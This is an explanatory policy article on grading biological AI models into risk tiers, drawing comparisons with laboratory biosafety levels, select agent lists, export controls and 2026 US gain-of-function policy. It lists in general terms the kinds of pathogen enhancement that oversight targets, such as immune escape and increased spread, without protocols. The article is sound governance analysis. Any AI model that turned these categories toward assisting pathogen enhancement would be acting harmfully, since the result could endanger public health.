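# Tiered risk classification schemes for biological AI models

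## Biological AI models and why proposals grade them

A biological AI model is an AI model trained mainly on biological data (DNA sequences, protein structures, laboratory test results) to predict or design biological things. Scientists use these models to develop vaccines, search for drugs and work out what genes do. Most would be of little use to someone who wanted to cause harm, but a few could help that person make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous. Several think tanks and academic groups therefore propose sorting the models into risk tiers. Developers of models in the lowest tier would have no obligations. Those with models in higher tiers would face increasing requirements, starting with disclosure, then adding tests of what the model can do and checks on its users, and finally a full review before release.

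### What goes in and what comes out

Language models, the general-purpose AI behind chatbots, take in text and return text, and people can try them on nearly any task they can put into words. Biological AI models are much narrower and differ a good deal from one another.

A structure predictor works out the shape of a protein. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's function depends on its shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that takes a protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences as input. It predicts the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. In a blind test in 2020, its typical error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared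 with 2.8 ångström for the next best method. Such a model only predicts structures, so a user cannot ask it for advice or a plan.

A protein design model does the reverse of structure prediction, starting with the desired properties and producing a protein to match. RFdiffusion3, which Butcher, Krishna and colleagues (2025) present in *De novo Design of All-atom Biomolecular Interactions with RFdiffusion3*, takes a list of requirements: how long the protein should be, what molecule it should bind, and where certain key atoms must sit. The program starts from randomly placed atoms and corrects their positions step by step until they form a protein that fits the list. A second program then usually chooses an amino acid sequence for that shape. Many of the proposed proteins fail. The team tested 190 candidate enzymes in the laboratory and found 35 that catalyzed the intended reaction repeatedly.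 Of five candidate DNA-binding proteins, one bound. Models that propose new sequences, proteins or genomes are called biological design tools, though Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, also count structure predictors.

Genome models are the biological models most similar to language models. DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and developers train a genome model to predict the next letter, much as they train a chatbot to predict the next piece of a word. Evo 2, one of the largest, has up to 40 billion adjustable numbers. Its developers trained it on more than 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, and it can process a million letters at once, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. The user supplies a stretch of DNA and the model continues it. *Semantic design of functional de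 novo genes from a genomic language model* describes giving the earlier Evo model partial genes from bacteria and other microbes to complete, and likens the task to autocomplete. Some genome models also let the user specify conditions such as a target species, according to *A comprehensive survey of genome language models in bioinformatics*.

Developers can train a chatbot to recognise and decline a harmful request, but a genome model receives only DNA, which doesn't show why the user entered it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, therefore conclude that safety has to depend mostly on controls outside the model.

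Models that predict viral properties return scores. *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (Thadani, Gurev and colleagues, 2023) describes one built to give vaccine makers a head start. It combines a deep-learning model of past viral sequences with structural and biophysical information, and scores each possible mutation by estimating how likely it is to let the virus escape the immune response. Using only sequences from before 2020, the model predicted the variation of the COVID-19 virus as accurately as large laboratory experiments did.

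### Dual use

That last type is also the clearest example of dual use, where knowledge or technology serves both peaceful and hostile ends. A vaccine maker wants to know which variants of a virus may spread or evade immunity, so that the next vaccine covers them. An attacker could use the same forecast to decide what to make. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), gives the similar example of tools that show how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads, which can guide vaccine development but could also help someone design a harmful variant. A developer cannot simply remove the harmful capability, because both users need the same correct answer. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, made the same point about weapons and antidotes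 in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

Much more work is needed to turn a forecast or a design into a weapon. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the think tank, says the remaining steps include obtaining materials, then building, testing and releasing the agent, with technical and practical barriers throughout. Chan and colleagues, reviewing the field in September 2026, knew of no published study in which AI had designed a new human pathogen that a laboratory then validated. Because the danger has not yet materialized, anyone who grades these models has to reason from what the models can do.

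### Code, data, weights and access

How much an outsider can do with a model also depends on which parts the developer releases. Carter and Butchello distinguish three: the code, the training data and the weights. The code sets out the model's architecture and algorithms. It may be all a reviewer needs to judge whether the method is new, but it can't make useful predictions on its own. The training data are the examples the model learns from. During training, as the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* explains, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The weights are the final values of those numbers.

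Anyone with a model's weights and code can run it, alter it and share it without being monitored. Someone with the code and training data but not the weights can train an equivalent model, given the skill and enough computing power. Withholding only the weights therefore just makes the model harder to obtain, and many biological models are small enough to train with modest computing power.

With access through an application programming interface (API), the developer keeps the model on a computer it controls, and users send inputs and receive outputs. The developer can keep a log, notice when someone sends an unusual number or pattern of requests, and cut that person off. Anyone may use a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 through an API, while academic and other non-commercial users may download the weights. Carter and Butchello point out that API access can also reach more people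 than a download, since running a downloaded model takes equipment and expertise that many biologists lack.

Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Guerra notes that developers of open-weight models can no longer enforce safety controls after release, and that other people can customise the model for good or bad purposes. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. For example, a laboratory might fine-tune a general protein model on its own measurements of one family of enzymes and get much better predictions for that family.

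Fine-tuning complicates any grading scheme, because a model may receive a low grade partly because of what its developers left out of the training data. Some developers have left out data on viruses. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warns, in remarks reported in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), that others could add such data back by fine-tuning if the data stay public. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which researchers recovered a modest part of an ability that a genome model's developers had tried to withhold. Some APIs also allow fine-tuning, but the host can see what users are doing.

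### The parts of a tiering scheme

Designing a tiering scheme means deciding what to classify, which measure to sort by, where to set the cut-offs, and which duties apply to each tier. Let *m*(*x*) be the measure for an item *x*, and let the cut-offs be *c*₁ < *c*₂ < … < *c*ₙ. The tier of *x* is one plus the number of cut-offs that *m*(*x*) meets or exceeds, so *n* cut-offs make *n* + 1 tiers. A single yes-or-no trigger is the case *n* = 1.

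Carter and Butchello classify whole models by the extent of each model's misuse-relevant capabilities, meaning things it can do that would materially help a person cause biological harm, and by some additional risk factors. They use descriptions and examples rather than numbers to convey three cut-offs, which separate four risk levels. The duties concern who may have the full model and who may use it through an API.

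Other proposals grade something other than the model as a whole. Chan and colleagues grade capabilities, such as protein design or drug screening, so one model can fall under several grades at once. China's five-tier classification puts applications of AI to pathogen design in the "major" or "especially major" tier, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) grade users, with three tiers of customer checks adapted from rules against money laundering. A model with one worrying capability among many low-risk ones may therefore get a high grade under a scheme that grades whole models, mostly low grades under one that grades capabilities, or no grade under one that grades only users.

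Carter and Butchello leave it largely to developers to assign the tier, since developers know their models best. They concede that many developers lack the biosecurity expertise and the resources for a full risk assessment. Developers also have an interest in a low tier. An outside assessor would have less at stake but would have to learn the model first.

Somebody also has to decide when to review the tier. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a roundtable at which one participant observed that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used AI models from 2022. Carter and Butchello want developers and biosecurity experts to revisit their guidance as technology advances and experience accumulates.

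### Several tiers or one trigger

The argument for grading biological AI models starts from their variety. "AI bio is not one thing," David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Under a rule with a single, low cut-off, a laboratory with a tool that predicts whether two proteins will stick together, which Carter and Butchello place at their lowest risk level, would have to file the same paperwork as a laboratory that trains a model on dangerous pathogens. A high cut-off would exempt models that call for a check on users but not a full review.

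Moulange and colleagues worry that heavy rules on low-risk tools would slow useful science, especially since many developers are academic laboratories or start-ups with little money for compliance. The Belfer Center treats regulating too heavily and too lightly as competing risks to national security, because the first could slow biomedical innovation and the second could allow catastrophic misuse. With a single cut-off, a regulator can reduce one of these mistakes only by making more of the other. Adding cut-offs eases that trade-off, which is a large part of their appeal. The International Dialogue on AI Safety recommended tiered oversight in the joint statement from its April 2026 meeting in London. The Federation of American Scientists lists risk-tiered managed access (letting only users who pass stated checks use a model or obtain its files) among its policy options.

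There is still a reasonable case for fewer tiers, because each added boundary creates another group of models just above or below it, whose classifications developers contest and assessors sometimes get wrong. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of AI regulation in the United Kingdom, includes an option close to a single threshold, which is to identify the design tools with the greatest potential for risk and require an assessment and safeguards for those. It also raises the possibility that governments would do better to start with reviews of the published evidence and voluntary guidelines.

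Schemes with more tiers also need a more precise measure of risk, and nobody has a very good one. Feldman and colleagues argue that scientists cannot yet predict biological function reliably, so they would rather check users. Chan and colleagues describe their own tiers as a heuristic, not a validated scoring system. They add that the same capability can change tier depending on its setting. For example, protein design counts as a moderate risk by itself but a higher one when the user can also order synthetic DNA. If assessors can tell the most dangerous models from the rest but cannot rank the rest, they have evidence for only two tiers, and in a four-tier scheme they would be guessing which models belong in the middle tiers.

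These objections weaken the case for many tiers, but they do less to support a single trigger. A yes-or-no rule also needs a measure, and its mistakes are bigger because a misclassified model is subject to every duty or none. A model placed one tier off should be subject to roughly the right duties, but only where neighbouring tiers carry similar ones. That is not the case at the line between models that developers may publish in full and models whose weights they must withhold, because nobody can recall published weights. A mistake there is about as serious as one under a single trigger, so assessors should probably spend most of their effort on that line.

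### What "proportionate" requires

People who favour tiers usually say that duties should be proportionate, which means at a minimum that they should rise with expected harm. Expected harm is the chance that someone successfully misuses the model, multiplied by the damage if they do. Carter and Butchello likewise hold that risk depends on the likelihood of successful misuse as well as on the model's capabilities. Even a small chance of misuse can justify a heavy duty if the damage would be on the scale of a pandemic.

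Proportionality also depends on how much the duty burdens legitimate users. A duty is worth imposing when Δ*p* × *H* is greater than *B* and no lighter duty would do nearly as well. Here *H* is the damage from misuse, Δ*p* is the amount by which the duty lowers the chance of misuse, and *B* is the benefits people lose because of the duty. Since Δ*p* is a change in risk, strict checks on a new model achieve very little if an equivalent model is already free to download, however alarming the new model's abilities. Nobody can estimate these quantities with any precision at present, so the formula is mainly a reminder to weigh the harm prevented against the benefits lost.

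*B* is easy to undercount. Restrictions can delay vaccine research and stop other scientists from reproducing a result or building on it. The losses also fall unevenly. Carter and Butchello report that tests of a user's legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions over those at newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, faces this problem with its own AI system. It plans to define clear, objective access criteria in advance so that responsible users anywhere can get what they need.

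In February 2026, more than 100 researchers applied similar reasoning to data in the journal *Science*. They proposed restricting a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data and leaving most biological data open. To limit the burden of restrictions on models, Carter and Butchello would require less of people who use a model through an API than of people who want the full model. This difference applies above the lowest risk level, and the reason for it is that an API's host can still monitor how the model is used.

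## Laboratory biosafety levels as a model for tiers

Many proposals for grading AI models borrow from the four biosafety levels that laboratories use when they work with microbes, and some borrow the name too. The AI company Anthropic grades its language models by AI Safety Levels, and a group of biosecurity researchers wants to grade pathogen data by Biosecurity Data Levels. The laboratory levels rank sets of precautions rather than how deadly germs are, and the same germ can call for different precautions depending on what someone is doing with it.

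### From risk group to biosafety level

Germs have a separate scale, the risk group. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) defines four groups, which appear in Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*:

- **Risk Group 1:** no disease in healthy adults.
- **Risk Group 2:** disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat.
- **Risk Group 3:** serious or lethal disease that doctors may be able to prevent or treat. The risk is high for the individual but low for the community.
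- **Risk Group 4:** disease that is likely to be serious or lethal and usually has no prevention or treatment. The risk is high for both.

These definitions cover how easily a germ spreads as part of the risk to the community. Stony Brook University lists other traits, including how many organisms it takes to infect someone, how long they survive in the environment and whether they already circulate locally. A germ's risk group can change. In 2024, NIH moved West Nile virus and Saint Louis encephalitis virus into Risk Group 2, according to UMBC's *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024).

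To choose containment, a laboratory first assesses the agent itself (NIH, 2024), then the planned work. The main American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, recommends six steps, which *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* summarises for AI regulators. Staff identify the hazards of the agent, identify the hazards of the procedure, choose a biosafety level, consult an outside expert or committee, check that the people doing the work are proficient, and keep reviewing the arrangements.

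The procedure can change the biosafety level. Some techniques produce aerosols, fine airborne droplets that people may inhale. On a Florida State University chart, certain agents go up one level if the work could create aerosols, involves antibiotic-resistant strains or is large-scale production.

Each biosafety level (BSL) keeps the precautions of the level below and adds more. BSL-1 requires standard laboratory practice, according to You On AI Encyclopedia's *Biosafety Levels*, an unsigned reference page. BSL-2 adds protective clothing and biosafety cabinets, ventilated enclosures that keep the agent away from the worker. BSL-3 adds controlled access, ventilated work areas and medical monitoring of staff. BSL-4 adds airlocks and full-body suits with their own air supply. According to a North Dakota State University chart based on an older edition of the manual, BSL-4 workers also change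 clothes on the way in, shower on the way out and decontaminate all material that leaves, and the laboratory occupies a separate building or an isolated zone.

### One organism at several levels

Risk groups "correlate with but do not equate to" biosafety levels, according to the University of Illinois. HIV, for example, belongs to Risk Group 3, but James Madison University's *Biosafety Level and Risk Group Determination* (2022) notes that an assessment may correctly place a project with HIV at BSL-2. Precautions for COVID-19 varied even more. The World Health Organization's summary of its new laboratory guidance (WHO, 2021) notes that people took rapid tests outside laboratories, while scientists isolating the live virus needed stricter precautions.

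The guidance itself, WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), gives a fuller example in a table. Most rows use the same imaginary germ, which spreads through the air, infects people at a low dose and responds to treatment, but vary the laboratory work done with it. The last row also changes the germ to one that no longer exists in nature.

| Work | Risk before precautions | Precautions | Risk that remains |
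|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on an inactivated sample | Very low | Core | Very low |
| Microscopy of a sputum sample | Low | Core | Very low |
| Growing the germ on a solid medium to test antibiotics | Medium | Heightened, such as a respirator | Low |
| Growing less than 50 ml to characterise a strain | High | Heightened, such as a biosafety cabinet | Low to medium |
| Growing more than 10 litres for an animal study | High | Heightened, such as a cabinet and a respirator | Medium |
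| Similar work with a globally eradicated germ | Very high | Maximum | Medium |

Someone who looked only at the germ would give the first five rows the same grade.

### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

The 2020 edition was the first to divide precautions into core, heightened and maximum measures. Earlier editions, from 1983 on, sorted organisms into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels. WHO says in the 2020 foreword that this led people to believe that an organism's risk group directly determined the level of laboratory it needed.

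*Risk-based reboot for global lab biosafety standards*, which Kojima, Makison Booth and colleagues wrote while revising the manual, describes laboratories that assumed all work with a Risk Group 3 organism had to happen at BSL-3, and so did not routinely assess the work itself. The matching numbers of the risk groups and biosafety levels encouraged this mistake.

Laboratories typically handled Ebola virus only in high-containment facilities, whatever the procedure, and Kojima and colleagues think this may have led countries to build more of those facilities than they needed. Many poorer countries could not run them without donors, and the upkeep took money from everyday laboratory work. Kojima and colleagues also saw no evidence that complex containment makes routine diagnostic work safer. A review of recent laboratory infections traced most of them to human factors, such as poor training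 and misuse of protective equipment.

Under the new manual, a laboratory rates the initial risk of its work from very low to very high, based on how likely an exposure or release is and how severe the consequences would be. The laboratory decides how much risk is acceptable and adds precautions until the remaining risk is below that level. Core requirements apply to all work with biological agents, and most clinical and diagnostic laboratories need nothing more. Heightened measures address particular dangers. For example, a procedure that creates aerosols needs equipment that captures them. Maximum containment is for the very small amount of work where an accident could be catastrophic.

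WHO still has three grades of precaution. The main difference is that a laboratory above the core requirements now picks measures to suit the work instead of following a set list. CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, the American manual, keeps its numbered levels but names "protocol-driven risk assessment", meaning assessment of the planned work, as its core principle.

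### What AI schemes should take from the change

An AI scheme repeats the old mistake if it sets duties from a model's grade alone. Like a risk group, the grade describes the harm the model could contribute to. Choosing suitable precautions also requires asking who will use the model, what they will use it for, and who can see what they are doing. Carter and Butchello partly account for this by asking less of API users than of people who want the full model.

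WHO also considers research on a germ riskier where the germ is absent from the surrounding area than where it is common, because more of the local population is susceptible. Similarly, a new AI model adds more risk when nothing like it is available than when people can already download an equivalent.

But WHO's method depends on knowing the procedure in advance, as a laboratory does. A developer who publishes a model's weights does not know what other people will do with them. The cautious course is then to assume the most dangerous plausible use, which is close to grading the model alone. Assessing the use makes most sense when the developer keeps the weights and can restrict what users do.

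Case-by-case assessment also takes skill. WHO expects each organisation to decide what risk is acceptable, within national rules, and to document its reasons. Many AI developers lack the expertise to do this, and a small academic group would find a fixed list of duties much easier to follow. A sensible compromise would keep fixed tiers as a starting point and let an assessor move a model up or down for stated reasons, much as the Florida State chart allows for microbes.

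### What carries over

*Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* makes the fullest case for the template, though its author disclaims expertise in biosafety. It argues that precautions that increase with risk would direct scarce safety money to the systems that need it and keep low-risk systems easy to use. The BMBL, the American biosafety manual, also includes profiles of known biological agents, and the essay suggests that AI developers could publish similar profiles of their models, with intended uses and risks. The You On AI Encyclopedia attributes three further reasons to Anthropic's team: laboratories choose the precautions before the work begins, the precautions are graded, and the rules are binding.

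The cumulative precautions of biosafety levels transfer easily to AI models. A scheme can require disclosure at one tier, add testing at the next, and add checks on users above that, so developers whose models move up a tier keep their existing measures. WHO says that combining measures also provides a backup when one fails. But it warns that a precaution can create new risks, as when several layers of protective clothing make a worker clumsy. Similarly, an access check could create risks if it were so slow that researchers shared the model files with each other.

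A shared vocabulary is also useful, because a funder who hears "BSL-3" knows roughly what sort of laboratory to expect. But the familiarity can mislead, and even within biosafety, countries describe their groups and levels inconsistently. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) states that its Biosecurity Data Levels refer to the laboratory system by name but that "there is no other relationship" between the two. A commentary published the next day, *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), nevertheless describes the data levels as modelled on the laboratory ones. Someone could easily conclude that level 3 data must come from a BSL-3 laboratory, the same kind of error WHO was trying to correct.

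Institutional review is probably the most practical part of laboratory biosafety to borrow. American universities already have biosafety committees, and Tennessee Tech's *TTU Guide to the NIH Guidelines* explains that these committees must approve certain experiments before they start. A university could ask a similar committee to review a model before its researchers release it, if some of the members understood machine learning.

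The committees' authority has limits. CDC describes the American manual as advisory, so the encyclopedia overstates its status by calling the framework binding. The NIH rules on engineered genetic material are binding, but as a condition of funding. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, they cover every such project at an institution that receives NIH support for this kind of research, including projects that NIH does not pay for. The same arrangement for biological AI models would not cover a start-up with no NIH money.

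### What does not carry over

David Manheim argues against comparing AI risk to biorisk in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024). Pathogens attack bodies, which change little and which scientists increasingly understand, while AI could also do damage through computer systems, politics and infrastructure. Biosafety also has decades of standards and well-known bodies that receive reports, but when Manheim wrote, AI had no comparable standards and no body to report to.

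Manheim was writing about AI in general, and his point about the range of targets matters less for biological AI models, where the main worry is pathogens and toxins. The lack of standards is a more serious problem for these models. He allows that similar strategies can sometimes work in both fields. One commenter replied that a difference between two things matters only if the argument relies on their being alike in that respect. Tiering relies on at least three such similarities: assessors know the hazard, laboratories can contain it, and inspectors can check that they have.

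Assessors usually have evidence about a microbe from people who caught it. Even when a laboratory receives an unknown agent, WHO advises it to ask about the patient's medical data, the severity of the outbreak and the origin of the sample. A new AI model has no such history. Its developers have to test it to find out what it can do, and they may miss an ability that nobody thought to test for. Fine-tuning may also add abilities later. When evidence is poor, the NDSU chart keeps close relatives of BSL-4 agents at BSL-4 until data justify a change. That is reasonable for a few relatives of deadly microbes, but regulators would impose a heavy burden if they applied the same rule to every unfamiliar AI model, since most pose little danger.

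Containment also works differently for models. BSL-4 precautions are meant to keep the organism inside the laboratory. Model weights are a file that anyone with access can copy exactly, leaving the original in place. A thief can also multiply a stolen microbe, but needs equipment and skill to keep it alive and grow it. Offering only API access is closer to laboratory containment, but users still receive the model's outputs, which may themselves be the danger if the model is a biological design tool.

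Laboratory inspectors can visit physical premises, and WHO notes that very few laboratories in the world have maximum containment facilities. Many biological AI models, however, need only modest computing power, so there may be no distinctive building to find. An inspector could check how well a developer protects its own copy of the model's weights but would learn little about copies elsewhere.

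Laboratory staff have a personal reason to follow biosafety rules, because they could be the first to fall ill. AI developers have no such direct incentive, which is why *Biosafety regulations BMBL and their relevance for AI* suggests that AI rules may need legal force. WHO defines biosafety as preventing unintentional exposure and release, and treats theft and misuse separately, under biosecurity, whereas the proposed tiers for biological AI models are aimed largely at people who intend harm and will look for ways round the rules. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) found that biosafety governance was much stronger than biosecurity governance, and that only one of the 27 countries with BSL-4 laboratories had comprehensive national legislation to oversee dual-use research.

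## Control lists: from listed pathogens to listed capabilities

Governments usually control dangerous biological materials by listing the pathogens and toxins that worry them most. Anyone who wants to keep or export a listed agent has to follow extra rules. Since 2004, US research policy has moved from listing agents towards listing harmful effects, such as making a virus spread more easily. Regulators could list the capabilities of AI models in much the same way, but they would also have to decide how capable a model must be before the list applies to it.

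### The US select agent list

The United States calls the pathogens and toxins on its main domestic list "select agents". The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists those that could severely threaten public health, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) lists those that threaten animals or plants. Under *42 U.S.C. § 262a*, the health secretary must consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is, how it reaches people, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it when deciding what to list. The secretary must also consider other relevant criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable people.

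No formula combines these criteria, so officials have to weigh them. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) justified listing the SARS virus by citing its impact on the public health system, the severity of the disease and the lack of vaccines or proven treatments. It added that the virus no longer seemed to circulate, so the population might have little immunity.

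Any organisation that possesses, uses or transfers a select agent must register and have adequate containment and physical security, suitably trained staff and complete records. The 2012 rule also created a more strictly regulated subset, Tier 1, for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, infrastructure or public confidence. It put 11 agents in Tier 1, including those that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox. An organisation with a Tier 1 agent must meet extra security standards, assess people before giving them access, and keep monitoring them afterwards. In August 2026, according to eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, nine of the 36 entries on the main HHS list were in Tier 1, but the SARS virus was not.

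Besides natural organisms, the list includes genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, and genetically modified versions of listed agents. One entry covers hybrids made by adding SARS virulence factors to the COVID-19 virus, so whether it applies depends on what a scientist did as well as on the organism.

HHS may exempt a weakened strain if it no longer poses a severe threat, but the rules apply again if anyone restores or enhances its virulence. Similarly, an AI scheme could remove a model from its low tier if someone restored a missing ability through fine-tuning.

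### The Australia Group and export licences

The select agent rules apply inside the United States. More than 40 countries and the European Union coordinate export controls through the Australia Group, an informal arrangement that aims to keep trade from contributing to chemical and biological weapons. Its common control lists include human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, and equipment for growing or handling them. The lists have no legal force of their own, so each member writes the entries into its national export law.

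An exporter whose product matches an entry applies to its own government for a licence. Officials look at the buyer, the destination and the stated use. They approve many sales, since vaccine makers and hospitals need the same goods. Members also tell one another when they refuse a licence. Another member should consult the one that refused before approving essentially the same sale.

Many equipment entries include a performance threshold. A fermenter, for instance, is covered only if it holds at least 20 litres. An automated DNA synthesizer meets the threshold if it is designed to produce continuous strands of more than 1,500 letters with an error rate below 5% in a single run. Exporters can check a product's specifications against these thresholds.

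The lists also cover some technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing a controlled design abroad can require a licence, just as shipping a machine can, but the controls exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. Software entries are narrow. The United States added one in 2021 for programs that work with controlled DNA synthesizers and can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. That entry depends on a listed machine, whereas a protein design model runs on ordinary computers.

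### From agents to effects

In 2004 the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after its chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. It recommended reviewing seven kinds of experiment before they began:

- showing how to make a vaccine ineffective
- making a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- making a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
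- making a pathogen spread more easily
- changing which hosts it can infect
- helping it evade diagnosis or detection
- helping someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon

None of these depends on a particular organism. But when the US government turned the idea into policy in 2012, it applied a similar set of effects only to research on 15 agents and toxins. Research on any other pathogen was outside the policy, even if it produced one of the effects.

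In May 2024, the government expanded both the list of agents and the list of experimental outcomes in a policy on dual-use research of concern (legitimate research whose results someone could readily misapply) and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Category 1 covered work that used an agent on the much longer list and could reasonably be expected to produce one of nine outcomes, if reviewers also judged it to be dual-use research of concern. Category 2 covered work expected to make a pathogen more capable of causing a pandemic, for example by helping it spread among people.

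Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that Category 2 applied regardless of which pathogen the scientist started with. They also note that the White House science office recommended oversight of computational models that could help design new biological agents or enhanced pandemic pathogens. Though only a recommendation, this brought AI models into the discussion of dual-use research.

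### The 2026 replacement

The 2024 policy took effect on May 6, 2025, one day after President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a revised or new policy within 120 days. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), took more than a year. It is dated July 20, 2026, and the White House released it eight days later. It replaces the 2024 policy and the earlier policies on dual-use research but leaves the select agent and export rules in place.

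The new policy has no list of agents. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", defined as research that aims for, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and that is capable of causing significant negative consequences for society. Wain-Hobson (2026) observes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the outcomes appeared in the Fink report. Two that did not are making a host population more susceptible and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent. Research that could potentially produce one of the outcomes may still receive funding after an independent federal body reviews it.

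The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including building models or using them to design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. An American university can therefore train a biological design tool and publish its weights without breaching the ban. The policy does apply when a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that came out of computational research and would meet the definitions. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor AI and biology.

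The policy may still require paperwork, because it counts bioinformatics as life sciences research and requires institutions with federal funding to evaluate all their life sciences research. It is unclear how this applies to a project that only trains a model.

Agencies have yet to fill in many of the details. One passage of the text gives them 120 days to issue guidance, and another gives them 180. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter period, which would end in mid-November 2026. Projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused until it sets its own requirements.

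### Writing a capability as a list entry

Pannu and colleagues, most of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, apply the same list of effects to biological AI models. They argue that these models do on a computer what scientists otherwise do by trial and error in the laboratory, so decades of work on dangerous experiments should help identify dangerous models. The seven categories in their 2024 paper match the outcomes in the 2026 policy. The right-hand column below gives examples in general terms.

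| Outcome | Related AI capability |
|---|---|
| More harmful disease | Designing traits that affect how severely a pathogen harms its host |
| Weaker immunity or vaccines | Designing viruses that escape existing immunity |
| Resistance to treatment, or harder detection | Designing traits or sequences with those effects |
| Greater stability or spread | Designing such traits, or predicting spread from genetic data |
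| New hosts or tissues | Designing changes in what a pathogen can infect |
| A more susceptible population | Designing agents that affect particular groups |
| Return of an eradicated agent | Guiding or automating the laboratory work |

They would start with capabilities that could lead to pandemics, since testing for every conceivable misuse would be impossible. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's later submission to the US AI Safety Institute, *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), suggests first reviewing what developers claim their models can do. Assessors could use that review to decide which models need technical tests.

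A category such as "designing viruses that escape immunity" is still too loose to use as a legal boundary. Many models could contribute a little to such a design, but nearly all of them would be useless for completing one. A workable entry also needs a test and a score at which the entry applies.

Pannu and colleagues report that by early 2024 Anthropic had a capability, a test and a threshold for its language models. The capability was helping non-experts answer advanced questions relevant to biological weapons. The test compared people using the model with people using only Google, and a gain in accuracy of more than 25% would trigger discussion with experts. Biological AI models need different tests because most do not answer questions in words.

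The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposes a test that scientists already use to measure model performance. In a deep mutational scan, a laboratory makes many versions of a protein, each with different mutations, and measures how well each version works. A model then predicts the same results without training on that task. ProteinGym, a public benchmark, includes 217 such sets of measurements, some from viral proteins.

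The developers of ESM3, a protein model, used this approach as a safety test. They compared versions trained with and without potentially concerning viral proteins. Leaving out those proteins worsened predictions about viral proteins without unduly harming predictions about other proteins. The test can therefore detect at least one difference that matters to a regulator.

A list entry based on this test might cover "models that predict the effects of mutations on viral proteins". Let *ρ*(*x*) be the average rank correlation between model *x*'s predictions and the laboratory measurements for a fixed set of viral proteins. A value of 1 would mean the model ranked every mutation correctly, and 0 would mean its ranking was no better than chance. The entry would apply when *ρ*(*x*) is at or above a threshold *c*.

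Choosing *c* is much harder than calculating *ρ*. A high score shows that a model can predict how mutations affect viral proteins, but not how much it would help someone make a dangerous virus. Vaccine researchers also want models that score highly. Pannu and colleagues concede that it is hard to quantify how much a model must speed up harmful work before it becomes a concern. They still want developers and governments to decide before testing what the thresholds are and what happens if a model crosses one. Otherwise, a developer could see the score first and then argue that it was acceptable.

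The AI Safety Institute defined the models in question partly by their ability to analyse or generate "novel" sequences, structures or functions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended deleting "novel", because every model draws on existing data and it is difficult to tell when an output is truly new. If the word stayed, a developer could avoid the rules by arguing that its model's designs were not new.

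### Certainty, speed and secrecy

A laboratory can look up whether it holds a select agent, but it is harder to decide whether an experiment "could result in significant negative societal consequences", especially when a mistake could cost the laboratory federal funding for up to five years. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) advises institutions that they must now evaluate all their life sciences research, including work that nobody considers high-risk. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the vague wording will make matters less clear.

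Companies that make DNA to order face similar uncertainty. From October 13, 2026, a US standard will call for them to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even when they resemble nothing on a government list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that officials had promised guidance before that date but had not issued it by October 2.

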